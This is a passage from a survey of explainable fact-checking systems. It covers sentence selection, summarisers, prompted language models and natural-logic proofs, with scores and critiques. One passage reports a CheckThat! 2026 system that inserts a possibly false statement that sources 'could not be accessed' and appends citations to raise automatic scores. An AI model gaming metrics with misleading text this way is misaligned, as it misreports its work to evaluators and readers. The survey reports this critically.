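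Jolly and colleagues also asked annotators to infer the label. Across both datasets and all annotators, they chose the correct label 67 times out of 120 with the unedited sentences and 60 times with the edited ones. These counts don't support the paper's conclusion that the edited explanations were the most useful for inferring the label.

The published examples include serious errors. One false claim was that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) might have to stop calling COVID-19 an epidemic because so few people were dying. The selected sentences included the decisive fact that deaths had fallen but "remained at the epidemic threshold, and were likely to increase". The editing program cut this to "deaths decreased, but". Pegasus then rewrote the fragment to say that deaths had decreased, "but that's what the latest CDC statement says". The result reads better but omits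 the reason the claim was false. A system that only copies whole sentences cannot make this mistake, although it can mislead by leaving out context.

In another experiment relevant to faithfulness, Jolly and colleagues trained a classifier to predict labels and selected the sentences that most influenced its output, as measured by gradients (how much the output changes with small changes to the input). For LIAR-PLUS, these sentences had a ROUGE-2 of 7.58, against 8.28 for the first six sentences of the article. The sentences that influenced the classifier were therefore quite different from those a journalist would cite, unless the gradients were misleading, which Jolly and colleagues considered possible.

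### When the answer is already in the article

All of these systems need a finished fact-checking article. In the Oregon example, a reporter traced the claim to its source, looked up the federal definitions and wrote the final sentence, which states that about a quarter of the children are poor, "not half". Biased TextRank only selected that sentence. Truong and Tian (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, call this set-up unrealistic because journalists write such articles only after they have verified the claim. Yang and colleagues made much the same objection in 2022 and added that fact-checks often appear late.

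The objection is right about automated fact-checking, because a system that condenses a journalist's reasoning has not shown that it can reason about evidence. It also does not need to predict a label that the article already gives. Condensing can still be useful. Jolly and colleagues mention that PolitiFact has started to put short overviews in its articles, and software could draft these. Atanasova and colleagues themselves named generating explanations from ordinary web pages as the obvious next step.

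*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) describes a competition that reverses the 2020 task. Systems receive the claim, the verdict and the source documents, and have to write the fact-checking article. In the organisers' earlier tests, language models wrote considerably worse articles than experts did, and were especially worse at building a coherent argument from the evidence. Atanasova and colleagues' system already had that argument in its input.

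### Selecting from raw reports

Yang and colleagues also selected sentences, but from reports that had not been fact-checked. Besides LIAR-RAW, they built RAWFC, which has 2,012 claims from Snopes. They searched Google for each claim's keywords and collected up to 30 results per claim. Removing fact-checking sites and anything published after Snopes's article left an average of 21. They reduced Snopes's labels to true, false and half, and counted "unproven" as half, although an unproven claim is not necessarily half true.

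Their system, CofCED, first narrows the reports and then the sentences:

1. DistilBERT turns the claim and every sentence into vectors, and another network combines the sentences of each report into a vector for the whole report.
2. A report selector ranks the reports by relevance to the claim and keeps at most 12 for RAWFC or 18 for LIAR-RAW.
3. A sentence selector adds up scores for a sentence's relevance to the claim, its information content and its importance within the report, then subtracts a score for repeating what the system has already selected. It converts the total into a probability.
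4. A classifier predicts the label from the claim, the reports and the selected sentences.

CofCED learns three decisions together: which reports to use, which sentences to select and which label to assign. For training, Yang and colleagues marked a sentence as a target if it was similar enough to the journalist's explanation in both wording and meaning.

For a false claim that the Nobel laureate Tasuku Honjo had called COVID-19 "man-made", the raw reports contained what a reader needs. CofCED's top-ranked sentence, from the news agency Xinhua, reported that Honjo had rejected such rumours. CofCED also selected a statement that Honjo had no Twitter account, which matters because a fake account had spread the story. It left out a sentence about his advice to the Japanese authorities.

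The reports often lack the sentences needed to explain a verdict. Another false claim in RAWFC is that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had started deportation proceedings against Melania Trump and her parents. Snopes explained that the story was fiction, in which the parents were named "Oedipus and Jezebel Beelzebub". The sample reports in the dataset discuss how Melania Trump's real parents obtained residency or citizenship, and none mentions the supposed proceedings, so no selection from those passages could explain why the claim is false. Glockner and colleagues found the same problem when they studied how journalists refute claims. Filtering also cannot guarantee that the reports are free of leaked verdicts, because other outlets repeat fact-checkers' findings, as Chrysidis and colleagues point out.

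CofCED reached a macro F1 of 0.511 on RAWFC, compared with 0.455 for the best earlier method. The test set has only 200 claims, so this gain amounts to about 11 claims. Without the sentence selector, macro F1 fell to 0.438, which suggests that discarding irrelevant text helps the classifier.

These explanations resembled the journalists' much less than explanations taken from finished articles did. On LIAR-RAW, CofCED's ROUGE-2 was 3.49, and even sentences chosen with access to the journalist's justification reached only 9.28. On LIAR-PLUS, the trained selector scored 13.51, and sentences chosen with access to the justification scored 22.23. The selection methods differ somewhat, but most of the gap must come from the input. Much of the earlier systems' success depended on being able to copy the journalist's own wording.

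Three annotators ranked explanations for 40 claims, as in the 2020 study. On LIAR-RAW, CofCED's average overall rank was 1.90, compared with 2.14 for Atanasova and colleagues' joint model, retrained on the same reports, and 1.44 for the journalists' explanations. On RAWFC, the two systems were nearly equal, at 1.94 and 1.99. Agreement on the overall ranking was again low, with an alpha of 0.31.

Wang and colleagues object that CofCED's selected sentences are separate fragments, with no reasoning connecting them to the verdict. Their 2026 system, G-Defense, uses a language model to write the explanations instead. It raised macro F1 to 0.643 on RAWFC but only to 0.316 on LIAR-RAW, and the best variants reached 0.655 and 0.325. Better use of evidence does not explain all of the improvement on RAWFC, because G-Defense still scored 0.558 there without the retrieved reports, more than CofCED had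 scored with them. Some of the claims, or Snopes's articles about them, may have been in the training data of GPT-3.5, the language model G-Defense uses.

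## Writing new explanation text with summarisers and language models

A system that selects sentences can only use what someone has already written. In the Milwaukee bus example, the chosen sentences contained every important fare, but the reader had to work out that the city's fares were about average. A system that writes new text can state this conclusion. It can also replace technical terms with simpler ones, which is why Kotonya and Toni preferred abstractive explanations for health claims. However, it can write sentences that no source supports.

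### A summariser trained on health claims

Kotonya and Toni trained a BERT-based summariser, separate from their PUBHEALTH classifier, to write short explanations. The summariser had already been trained to condense news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail. Its input is the claim and all the article's sentences, ranked by similarity to the claim. Neither model receives the other's output, so the explanation can contradict the label. Kotonya and Toni left that problem to future work.

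To test whether training on health data helps, they trained one version of the summariser on PUBHEALTH and another on the same number of items about other subjects. Both training sets had the same share of items from each website, so neither version had a better chance to learn a website's style. The table gives both versions' scores on PUBHEALTH's test set.

| Explanation | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
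| First three sentences of the article | 29.01 | 10.24 |
| Summariser trained on other subjects | 31.42 | 12.38 |
| Summariser trained on health | 32.30 | 13.46 |
| Sentences chosen using the reference | 39.24 | 14.89 |

Health data raised ROUGE-2 by about one point, but in the one example that Kotonya and Toni print, the health version's explanation is worse. The example is a false claim that, under Obamacare, Medicare pays for hospital patients aged 76 and older only if their primary care physician admits them. The general version's output correctly states that nothing in the law requires this. The health version's output copies the "What's true / what's false" format from Snopes but puts a true statement, that the law sets no upper age limit, under "What's false".

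The health version generated the explanation that the law does not oblige Medicare to admit patients "after paying the Part B deductible". A deductible is the amount that patients pay before their insurance does, which is irrelevant to the claim. Medicare is an insurer and does not admit anyone to hospital. The explanation also omits the physician, who is the point of the claim. Five annotators who judged 25 claims did not clearly favour the health version, which did better on two measures of coherence and worse on a third.

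### One model for the explanation and the label

Brand and colleagues objected that when a separate model writes the explanation, it is not describing how the classifier reached its label. Their alternative, E-BART, produces both outputs from a single copy of BART, the text-generation model that EX-FEVER's and AVeriTeC's baselines also use. BART has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. E-BART works in four steps:

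1. The encoder reads the claim and the evidence.
2. The decoder writes the explanation word by word, using the encoder's output and the words it has already written.
3. The decoder processes the finished explanation again, and the system takes its final state, a vector that can reflect every word of the explanation.
4. A small network turns this vector into a probability for each label.

Training reduces a weighted sum of two errors, where α is a number between 0 and 1:

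total loss = α × explanation loss + (1 − α) × label loss

E-BART is a joint model, but it also produces the explanation before the label. The label still need not depend on the explanation, because the decoder has access to the encoder's representation of the claim and evidence when it computes the final state. During training, the decoder processes explanations from e-FEVER, which GPT-3 wrote, but in use it processes the ones E-BART generates.

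To compare with E-BART, Brand and colleagues trained two separate BART models on the same data, one for labels and one for explanations. The separate classifier was right for 78.9% of claims and E-BART for 78.2%, so writing explanations as well barely reduced E-BART's accuracy. ROUGE-2 was 63.6 for the separate generator and 64.4 for E-BART.

Without the "not enough info" claims, E-BART's accuracy was 87.2%. Brand and colleagues consider this the fairer figure, and give as an example FEVER's claim that the director of *Marnie* was "The Master of Nothing". FEVER labels the claim "not enough info", but E-BART chose "refuted", and its explanation cites the evidence that Alfred Hitchcock was "The Master of Suspense". Brand and colleagues think E-BART was right. But Thorne and colleagues had told FEVER's annotators that a Colombian singer might also be Canadian. By that standard, evidence of one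 nickname doesn't rule out another, which supports FEVER's label.

### The judge test and the crowd study

To test whether E-BART's explanations agree with its labels, Brand and colleagues trained another BART classifier, the "judge", to predict e-FEVER's labels from the claims and GPT-3's explanations. They then gave the judge each claim with a generated explanation. Its label matched the system's prediction 86.8% of the time for E-BART and 85.8% for the separate models.

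Brand and colleagues call this some evidence for joint training, but not conclusive proof. The judge also read the claim, whose wording often reveals the label in FEVER, so it could have recovered some labels without the explanation. Even perfect agreement would not make the explanations faithful, and a high average still allows contradictions like the one for *The Millers*, where E-BART wrote that the evidence "does not say" whether CBS aired the show and then labelled the claim supported.

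The crowd study tested whether the explanations help people. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged 52 FEVER claims, half of them true, with ten people per claim. One group saw only the claim, and a second group also saw E-BART's explanation.

| Outcome | Claim only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False claims rejected | 138 of 260 | 167 of 260 |
| True claims accepted | 226 of 260 | 213 of 260 |
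| Correct by majority vote | 43 of 52 | 47 of 52 |

Brand and colleagues report that individual accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.74, although their counts give 0.73 rather than 0.74. They conclude that explanations make people better at spotting misinformation and more sceptical. Part of the effect was indiscriminate scepticism, since the second group answered "false" 42 more times than the first, and 13 of those extra answers were about true claims. Brand and colleagues use *The Millers* to illustrate the effect, but that claim is true, so the explanation would have misled any reader it made sceptical.

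### What a summariser should read

Russo and colleagues tested 480 ways of turning a fact-checking article into a justification, each on two datasets, LIAR++ and FullFact. LIAR++ is their cleaned version of LIAR-PLUS. Unlike Alhindi and colleagues, they kept the sentences that announce PolitiFact's rating, because they wanted to generate justifications rather than predict labels. FullFact has 1,838 claims from the website of the British organisation Full Fact, which displays each verdict separately from the article. Full Fact's verdicts average 30 words, compared with 114 for PolitiFact's.

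The simplest methods copy the first sentences of the article, the sentences most similar to the rest of the article (the LexRank algorithm), or the sentences most similar to the claim. The combined methods pass the selected sentences to a summariser, which rewrites them. The table gives ROUGE-2 scores for the three copying methods and for one version of the summariser Pegasus, which received the sentences most similar to the claim.

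| Method | LIAR++ | FullFact |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the first sentences | 12.0 | 8.2 |
| Copy with LexRank | 12.0 | 8.3 |
| Copy those most similar to the claim | 15.8 | 11.4 |
| Pegasus, no training on fact-checks | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| Pegasus, trained on the selected sentences | 23.8 | 11.3 |
| Pegasus, trained on the sentences and the claim | 26.1 | 13.8 |

Copying was better than rewriting when there was no suitable training data, but with such data, rewriting was much better on LIAR++. Part of that gain must come from stock phrases, because PolitiFact's verdicts usually begin by repeating the claim and end with a sentence such as "We rate this claim False". A trained model can produce both without explaining anything.

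Adding the claim to the input probably helps the model choose which facts to keep, as well as giving it something to copy. Copying alone doesn't explain the gains well, because Full Fact's verdicts repeat much less of the claim than PolitiFact's do, yet adding the claim raised Pegasus's ROUGE-1 by 3.6 points on FullFact and only 1.3 on LIAR++.

In one FullFact example, rewriting improves the explanation but also introduces an error. The claim is that there have been 1,400 deaths and a million injuries "from Covid-19 vaccinations" in the UK. The copied sentences confirm that the medicines regulator had received reports of just over 1,470 deaths following vaccination, which makes the claim look true. The Pegasus version adds the essential point that a death after vaccination does not prove that the vaccine caused it. But it begins with "This is technically correct", which is wrong because the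 claim attributes the deaths to the vaccines.

Russo and colleagues also trained each model on one dataset and tested it on the other. Pegasus's ROUGE-2 fell from 13.8 to 10.5 on FullFact and from 26.1 to 8.7 on LIAR++, where it was well below the score for copying sentences. Russo and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in style rather than worse explanations, and their examples partly support this. For instance, a model trained on PolitiFact's verdicts ended its explanation of a Full Fact claim about university applications with "We rate this claim True".

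In their other example, PolitiFact had found no official condemnation of people who celebrated the 9/11 attacks, but many condemnations of the attacks. A model trained on Full Fact's verdicts wrote that there was "no official condemnation from a Muslim-majority nation", without specifying that this meant condemnation of the people who celebrated. Its next sentence mentions many official condemnations of the attacks, so the explanation seems to contradict itself. Russo and colleagues did not have people rate the explanations, so nobody knows how common such errors were.

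A single Pegasus model trained on both LIAR++ and FullFact matched the models trained on each dataset alone, with ROUGE-2 scores of 26.1 on LIAR++ and 14.3 on FullFact. It evidently learned to distinguish the two datasets' styles. However, the models trained on LIAR++ occasionally ended explanations of true statements with "we rate this statement as false", which would give the wrong verdict to a reader who skips to the end. Russo and colleagues attribute this error to how often that sentence appears in the training data.

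### Writing from source documents

All the summarisers tested on LIAR++, FullFact and PUBHEALTH need a finished article about the claim. *Automatic Explanation Generation For Climate Science Claims*, by Xing, Bhatia and colleagues, describes an early system that does not need one. It searches research abstracts and reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for relevant passages. A summariser called PRIMERA then takes the claim and the passages together and generates a label followed by an explanation. The reference explanations are evidence sentences from an existing dataset, so they do not always explain much.

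Retrieval helped only modestly. PRIMERA predicted the right label for 60% of claims with the retrieved passages and 56% from the claim alone. Its ROUGE-1 score was 33 with the passages and 29 without them.

Xing and colleagues read the 50 explanations with the lowest ROUGE-1 scores. They judged 56% insufficient because they contained relevant keywords but did not explain the label. Another 14% copied the claim, and 10% were hallucinations, fluent text that the sources do not support. The remaining 20% were good explanations that shared few words with the reference. For the refuted claim that climate change "need not endanger anyone", one hallucinated explanation supported the claim by saying that climate change "does not endanger anyone, especially low-income people".

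Xing and colleagues traced 21 of the 28 insufficient cases to the search, which had returned passages that shared keywords with the claim but were not relevant to it. A better text generator would not have fixed these cases. AVeriTeC's baseline later had the same weakness in its search.

JustiLM, which Fengzhu Zeng and Wei Gao published in 2024, also generates explanations from retrieved documents, but its training uses the finished fact-checking article as well, which Truong and Tian describe as an auxiliary training signal. At test time the system needs only the claim and the documents, so the article can't give away the answer, and in principle the system could handle a new claim.

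To train and test JustiLM, Zeng and Gao built a dataset called ExClaim (unrelated to the 2023 paper of that name). Its reference justifications are the concluding paragraphs of fact-checking articles. Its documents come from WatClaimCheck, an earlier collection of the sources that the fact-checkers had consulted. Someone checking a new claim would first have to find such sources, so the test leaves out a large part of fact-checking.

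### Prompted language models

Large language models let researchers describe the task in a prompt instead of training a model for it. For *Tell Me Why*, Zarharan, Wullschleger and colleagues tested seven models on PUBHEALTH, including GPT-4, Llama-70B and Vicuna-13B. They prompted all seven with no examples (zero-shot) and with up to eleven (few-shot). They also fine-tuned the two smallest, training them further on PUBHEALTH. In the explanation task, the prompt gave the correct label and asked for the reasons. In the joint task, the model had to supply the label and the reasons. Because the articles were long, GPT-3.5 summarised each one first, and the models read only the summary.

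Fine-tuned Mistral-7B predicted labels best, with a macro F1 of 72.0, barely above the 70.5 that Kotonya and Toni's SciBERT classifier reached in 2020. Zero-shot GPT-4 reached 53.2. All these models are now several generations old.

Five annotators then spent about 250 hours rating 520 explanations, 52 from each of ten set-ups. The table compares some of the results with ROUGE-2 scores. An explanation passed the content criteria if it led the annotator to the right label, left out nothing important and added nothing from outside the context. To pass all seven criteria, it also had to be consistent with itself and with the context, and avoid repeating itself or the claim.

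| Explanation | ROUGE-2 | Passed on content | Passed on all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, zero-shot, label given | 7 | 76.9% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4, few-shot, label given | 9 | 42.3% | 38.5% |
| Vicuna-13B, fine-tuned, label given | 15 | 36.5% | 25.0% |
| Vicuna-13B, few-shot, joint task | 8 | 67.3% | 48.1% |
| Vicuna-13B, fine-tuned, joint task | 15 | 42.3% | 40.4% |
| Journalists | – | 25.0% | 19.2% |

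Fine-tuning nearly doubled ROUGE-2 scores but did not produce the best-rated explanations. Zarharan and colleagues find this unsurprising because fine-tuned models imitate the journalists' explanations, which were rated lowest.

Many of PUBHEALTH's reference texts are poor explanations, but the set-up also put the journalists at a disadvantage. Half of their explanations contained information from outside the context, compared with at most 38% for any model. If the annotators used GPT-3.5's summary as the context, as the models did, journalists lost credit for mentioning relevant facts that GPT-3.5 had cut. These scores therefore don't show that GPT-4 explains health claims better than journalists do.

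The summaries also contained some of the explanation that the models were supposed to write. One false claim is that the Obama administration shut down the Amber Alert programme, which broadcasts news of abducted children, during a government shutdown. GPT-3.5's summary calls the claim false twice and explains that the states run the programme. Zero-shot Llama-70B copied nearly all of this as its explanation. Given a few examples, it wrote only that the programme "was not shut down during the government shutdown", which denies the claim without giving a reason. Few-shot GPT-4 added details about federal funding for the programme that are not in the summary. For "unproven" claims, some models produced text unrelated to the claim or the context.

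*Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) reports a similar but smaller test of newer models, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 wrote justifications for 50 French and 50 German claims. A language model judge ranked them in that order. Three human annotators also ranked Gemini first, but only one of them assessed the French claims. These models, too, worked from fact-checking articles.

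### Giving the model the verdict

Zarharan and colleagues found that models given the verdict tended to summarise the context, using 123 words on average. When models had to predict the verdict as well as explain it, they used 94 words, and the researchers judged these explanations better and more realistic. The ratings only partly support that judgement. Without the verdict, zero-shot GPT-4's pass rate on all seven criteria rose slightly, from 36.5% to 38.5%, but its pass rate on content fell from 76.9% to 59.6%. Some fall was inevitable, because a model that has to predict the verdict can get it wrong and then produce an explanation for the wrong verdict.

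*TRACE* (2025) uses separate models for scoring and explanation. The first gives a statement a reliability score. The second, which was not trained for this task, receives the statement, the score and instructions to justify the score in bullet points. To check that the justification reflects the first model's reasons, the developers changed the score, for example from 0.3 to 0.8, and measured whether the text changed to match. But a matching change would only show that the second model's text depends on the score in its prompt. If the model can justify either score, its bullet points can't show why the first model gave the one it did.

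Sahnan, Corney and colleagues (2025) interviewed four professional fact-checkers for *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* One said that language models invent arguments and web addresses to fit the verdict. Another expected the models to summarise the evidence instead of making the argument an article needs.

Sahnan and colleagues then built QRAFT, which writes a full article from the claim, the verdict and the evidence. One copy of GPT-4o-mini extracts the relevant facts and plans an outline, and another writes the draft. GPT-4o, as editor, asks ten questions about unclear passages and lists corrections, and the cycle can repeat up to five times. On automatic measures over 1,227 claims, QRAFT beat JustiLM and a single GPT-4o-mini prompt, but professional fact-checkers preferred articles written by people. Since a fact-checker supplies the verdict, the study does not show what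 QRAFT would write if the verdict were wrong.

At CheckThat! 2026, the competition that set the same task, Truong and Tian measured the effect of giving a model the verdict. On 200 claims, Llama-3.1-8B's average score rose from 0.313 with a plain prompt to 0.430 with one that included the verdict. Most of the gain was in citations, whose precision rose from 0.051 to 0.210. Entailment, which measures how far the generated article supports what the fact-checker's article says, rose only from 0.298 to 0.311. Truong and Tian suggest that a model given the verdict can concentrate on its sources. But the two prompts may have differed in other ways, and clearer instructions about citing could have had the same effect.

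On the 1,158 test claims, their system ranked third of nine with a score of 0.428, while a baseline using the much larger GPT-5-mini scored 0.272. Its entailment score was slightly lower than the baseline's, 0.295 against 0.298. Nearly all of its lead came from evidence coverage, the share of supplied sources that the article cites, where it scored 0.902 against 0.329.

Some of that coverage is artificial. The program sets aside documents that are nearly empty or have little in common with the claim, then adds a sentence to the article listing them as sources that "were consulted but could not be accessed". This sentence can be false, since documents set aside for having little in common with the claim may have been accessible. The program also appends a citation for any source that the article names but does not cite. Truong and Tian acknowledge that both steps are meant to raise the automatic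 scores.

Fact-checking systems can at least avoid inventing web addresses. In *CAAFC* (2026), three downloadable models of 27 to 120 billion parameters checked claims using pages found through Google. On a cleaned version of AVeriTeC, each chose the right label for about 89% of claims. The researchers report that the links retrieved for the justifications all worked and supported the evidence they accompanied. Readers can use such links to check the facts, but the links don't show which facts determined the label.

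Stronger models also do not reliably write explanations that expose their own mistakes. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) counts a justification as good if it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. In tests on mathematics and factual questions, justifications did not consistently improve by this measure with larger models, further training after the initial stage, changes of style or better-calibrated confidence. For factual questions, the paper's remedy adds information from an external fact-check, which is what an automated fact-checker is supposed to provide.

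## Proofs that determine the verdict

Some systems produce the explanation first and compute the label from it with fixed rules, instead of asking a model to justify a label. The explanation is a proof in the loose sense that anyone can follow its steps to the same label.

### Rules over stored facts

*ExFaKT* (Gad-Elrab, Stepanova and colleagues, 2019) uses Horn rules, which state that if certain facts hold, another fact follows. It uses these rules to rewrite a fact that is hard to find as several that are easier to find, then looks for those in text and in a knowledge graph. For example, to check whether a woman is a French citizen, a program might use the rule that people born in French towns are French citizens, then look up her birthplace. The explanation consists of the facts found and the rules used.

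Rules like this one have exceptions, so *Explainable Fact Checking with Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (Ahmadi, Lee and colleagues, 2019) combines rules with probabilities. Its software discovers the rules automatically, searches the web for facts missing from the graph, and then lists the facts that support or contradict the claim. Ahmadi and colleagues wanted to make these lists easier to read, and *Rule2Text* (2025) uses language models to put such rules into ordinary prose. A more serious limitation is that the claim must state a link between two entities, and knowledge graphs cover less than Wikipedia's text.

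### Relations between phrases

*ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021) instead builds proofs from sentences using natural logic, which compares phrases directly, without translating them into formulas. It pairs each phrase of the claim with a phrase from the evidence and assigns a relation to the pair. The definitions of these relations treat a phrase as the set of things it describes. In the table, C is the set for the claim's phrase, E is the set for the evidence's phrase, and U is everything under discussion.

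| Relation | Definition | Evidence phrase | Claim phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | E = C | "Southampton F.C." | "Southampton F.C." |
| Forward entailment | E ⊂ C | "is a professional association football club" | "is a soccer team" |
| Reverse entailment | E ⊃ C | "novel" | "The Trial" |
| Negation | E ∩ C = ∅ and E ∪ C = U | "is not a short story" | "is a short story" |
| Alternation | E ∩ C = ∅ and E ∪ C ≠ U | "is a novel" | "is a short story" |
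| Independence | None of the above | "attracting" | "feeds" |

Negation and alternation both mean that the two phrases cannot describe the same thing. With alternation, both can be wrong, since a work may be a play rather than a novel or a short story. Natural logic has a seventh relation, cover, but it is so rare that ProoFVer uses independence in its place.

### From relations to a label

A finite automaton, a simple program that moves between a fixed number of states according to its input, turns the relations into a label. ProoFVer's automaton has one state for each FEVER label and uses the transitions from *NaturalLI* (Angeli and Manning, 2014). It starts at "supported" and processes the relations from left to right, and its final state is the label.

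| Next relation | From supported | From refuted | From not enough info |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Supported | Refuted | Not enough info |
| Forward entailment | Supported | Not enough info | Not enough info |
| Reverse entailment | Not enough info | Refuted | Not enough info |
| Negation | Refuted | Supported | Not enough info |
| Alternation | Refuted | Not enough info | Not enough info |
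| Independence | Not enough info | Not enough info | Not enough info |

For the claim "Southampton F.C. is a soccer team", the first pair is the club's name in both texts, an equivalence, so the automaton stays at "supported". Every professional association football club is a soccer team, so the second pair is a forward entailment. The automaton again stays at "supported", which becomes the label.

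In Krishna and colleagues' example of a refuted claim, the proof has three pairs of claim and evidence text. The first is an equivalence. In the second, the claim calls a work a "short story" and the evidence calls it a "novel", and this alternation moves the automaton to "refuted". The third is another equivalence, which leaves the state unchanged, so the final label is "refuted".

The order of the phrases can affect the verdict. Suppose a claim calls *The Trial* a short story by a European writer, and the evidence calls it a novel by Franz Kafka. After the title, the relation for the genre is alternation, which takes the automaton to "refuted", and the relation for the author is forward entailment, which then takes it to "not enough info", although the evidence refutes the claim. If the author came before the genre, the label would be "refuted". Angeli and Manning acknowledge that a fixed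 left-to-right order causes occasional errors.

### Writing proofs and finding some to learn from

BART generates ProoFVer's proofs from the claim and five retrieved sentences. Krishna and colleagues restrict which words it can produce at each point. It must copy the claim's phrases from the claim in order, from beginning to end, and each evidence phrase must be an unbroken run of words from the evidence. After each pair of phrases, it must choose a relation. BART therefore can't invent a quotation, but it can pair the wrong phrases or choose the wrong relation.

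FEVER has no proofs to train on, so Krishna and colleagues had a program construct them:

1. Split the claim into phrases and match each with the most similar phrase in the evidence.
2. Assign the relations that are easy to determine. Identical phrases are equivalent, and an extra negation word means negation. For other pairs, consult a database of paraphrases, the dictionary WordNet and the knowledge graph Wikidata. Two members of the same category, such as the films *Rashomon* and *Inception*, get alternation.
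3. Try every possible relation for the remaining pairs, and discard any sequence that would not lead the automaton to the claim's correct label.
4. Choose among the remaining sequences using FEVER's records of how annotators altered each claim, for example by negating it or making it more specific.

Step 3 left two candidates for 94% of claims. When Krishna and colleagues skipped step 4 and chose arbitrarily among the remaining candidates, ProoFVer's accuracy on the development set fell from 80.2% to 58.3%. A classifier trained on 60,000 claims to predict the alterations could replace most of the records, and ProoFVer's accuracy was then 78.6%. The procedure also required some manual work, including choosing relations for the 2.55% of claims that had no candidates left.

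### Accuracy on ordinary and altered claims

ProoFVer labelled 79.5% of FEVER's test claims correctly, the highest label accuracy on the public leaderboard at the time. A conventional classifier with the same retrieval system labelled 79.2% correctly, so requiring a proof did not make the labels less accurate.

The advantage was much larger on the symmetric claims, which Schuster and colleagues designed to stop systems from guessing the verdict from a claim's wording. On a test set of 712 pairs, ProoFVer scored 81.7% and the next best system 68.5%. After further training on other symmetric pairs, ProoFVer and two rivals scored between 84.9% and 85.9%, but the rivals lost more than 9 points on ordinary claims, while ProoFVer lost less than 3.

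On FEVER 2.0, whose claims were meant to cause errors in fact-checking systems, ProoFVer scored 82.8%, against 82.5% for the best earlier system, a difference of about two of the 766 claims. Adding superfluous evidence changed ProoFVer's "supported" or "refuted" label for 5.7% of claims, compared with 9.4% for the classifier with the same retrieval system.

### Predicting the label from the proof

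Unlike Atanasova and colleagues, Krishna and colleagues asked people to predict the label the model had chosen, which tests whether a reader can follow the system even when it is wrong. Fifteen people, all with backgrounds in computing or related fields, judged 60 claims. For some claims they saw the proof and the evidence sentences it quoted, and for others all five retrieved sentences and no proof.

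| Model's label | Correct predictions with proof | Correct predictions with evidence only |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 91.7% | 73.3% |
| Refuted | 86.7% | 70.0% |
| Not enough info | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| All | 81.7% | 69.4% |

Part of this advantage comes from how the comparison was set up. Krishna and colleagues replaced the logical symbols with phrases such as "Evidence span contradicts the claim span", which nearly reveals the label. The proofs also came with only the relevant evidence sentences, and having fewer sentences to read might have helped on its own. For claims labelled "not enough info", the proofs made almost no difference, partly because people filled gaps in the evidence from their own knowledge.

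### What the guarantee covers

Krishna and colleagues call ProoFVer "faithful by construction". *SoK*, a review of formal methods in fact-checking by Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), repeats the description. The automaton receives only the relations, so anything else can affect the label only through them. This is an advantage over E-BART, whose label need not depend on its explanation.

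But the guarantee applies only after BART has chosen the relations. BART has access to the whole claim and all the evidence when it chooses them, and the proof doesn't show why it chose one relation over another. Suppose BART has learned that claims containing "failed to" are usually false. It can assign "negation" to that phrase regardless of the evidence, and the automaton will return "refuted". The label would still follow from the relations, even though BART had based them on the claim's wording. The training proofs may encourage such shortcuts, because step 3 kept sequences that led to the correct label, whether or not each relation was correct.

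Aly, Strong and Vlachos (2023), in *QA-NatVer*, found signs of this problem. They had people check 114 relations in proofs for 20 claims, some from ProoFVer and some from their own system. Only 63.4% of ProoFVer's relations were correct, although with their retrieval system it labels 78.5% of the claims in FEVER's development set correctly. Even when the claim and evidence phrases were identical, ProoFVer chose the wrong relation 16.3% of the time, usually independence. A single independence relation fixes the label at "not enough info", so a network that has learned to predict that label can attach the relation to any phrase.

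Aly and colleagues suspect that ProoFVer learned shortcuts from its noisy training proofs, but they did not test what led it to choose each relation. The results on symmetric claims are evidence that it relied less on the claim's wording than the models it was compared with.

A wrong relation is also a false statement about the evidence. Kekatos and colleagues write that ProoFVer guarantees by construction that the evidence entails the justification, but this can't be right if more than a third of the relations in the sample were wrong. A proof can be faithful in the limited sense that it produces the label, without being grounded in the evidence.

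### LOREN's optional rules

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *LOREN*, also judge a claim phrase by phrase. For the claim that Donald Trump won the 2020 election, LOREN generates a question about each phrase, answers it from the evidence and puts the answer into the claim. The result "Donald Trump lost the 2020 election" identifies "won" as the error. By Chen and colleagues' rules, a claim is refuted if any phrase is refuted and supported if every phrase is supported. Otherwise there is not enough information. During training, LOREN applies the rules to probabilities:

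P(claim supported) = product of P(phrase supported)

P(claim refuted) = 1 − product of (1 − P(phrase refuted))

If three phrases have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 of being supported, and 0.05, 0.05 and 0.7 of being refuted, the claim has a probability of 0.16 of being supported and 0.73 of being refuted. The remaining 0.11 goes to "not enough information".

ProoFVer's automaton determines the label, but here a neural network chooses it from the phrase verdicts, the whole claim and the evidence. The rules only affect training, which penalises the network for departing from them. The network's label matched the rules' label for 96.1% of claims. Chen and colleagues present this as a measure of faithfulness, but it measures only consistency. When they removed the penalty, agreement fell to 53.9% but label accuracy stayed at 81.1%, so the network evidently did not need sensible phrase verdicts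 to choose a label.

The phrase verdicts can still help someone correct a claim. Chen and colleagues marked the false phrases in 100 refuted claims by hand, and LOREN found those phrases with a precision and recall of about 76%.

### Asking about one pair of phrases at a time

QA-NatVer keeps the automaton but determines each relation by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about a pair of phrases, such as whether "in New Jersey" excludes "in New Orleans". Each question contains only the two phrases, so a suspicious word elsewhere in the claim can't influence the answer. The system also tries joining neighbouring phrases. In one example, "was incapable" and "of writing" are hard to compare with the evidence separately, but "She also wrote four books" clearly negates the joined phrase "was incapable of writing".

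Aly and colleagues trained QA-NatVer on 32 claims with handmade proofs. It reached 64.0% on FEVER, or 70.3% with a stronger language model, whereas ProoFVer reached 36.2% with the same 32 claims. People judged 87.8% of QA-NatVer's relations correct. In another study, six participants correctly predicted the system's label from 90% of QA-NatVer's proofs and 76.9% of ProoFVer's.

However, QA-NatVer brings the rest of the claim back in when it chooses a proof. Different ways of joining phrases produce different proofs, and it picks the one with the highest score:

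proof score = average probability of the relations + probability of the label

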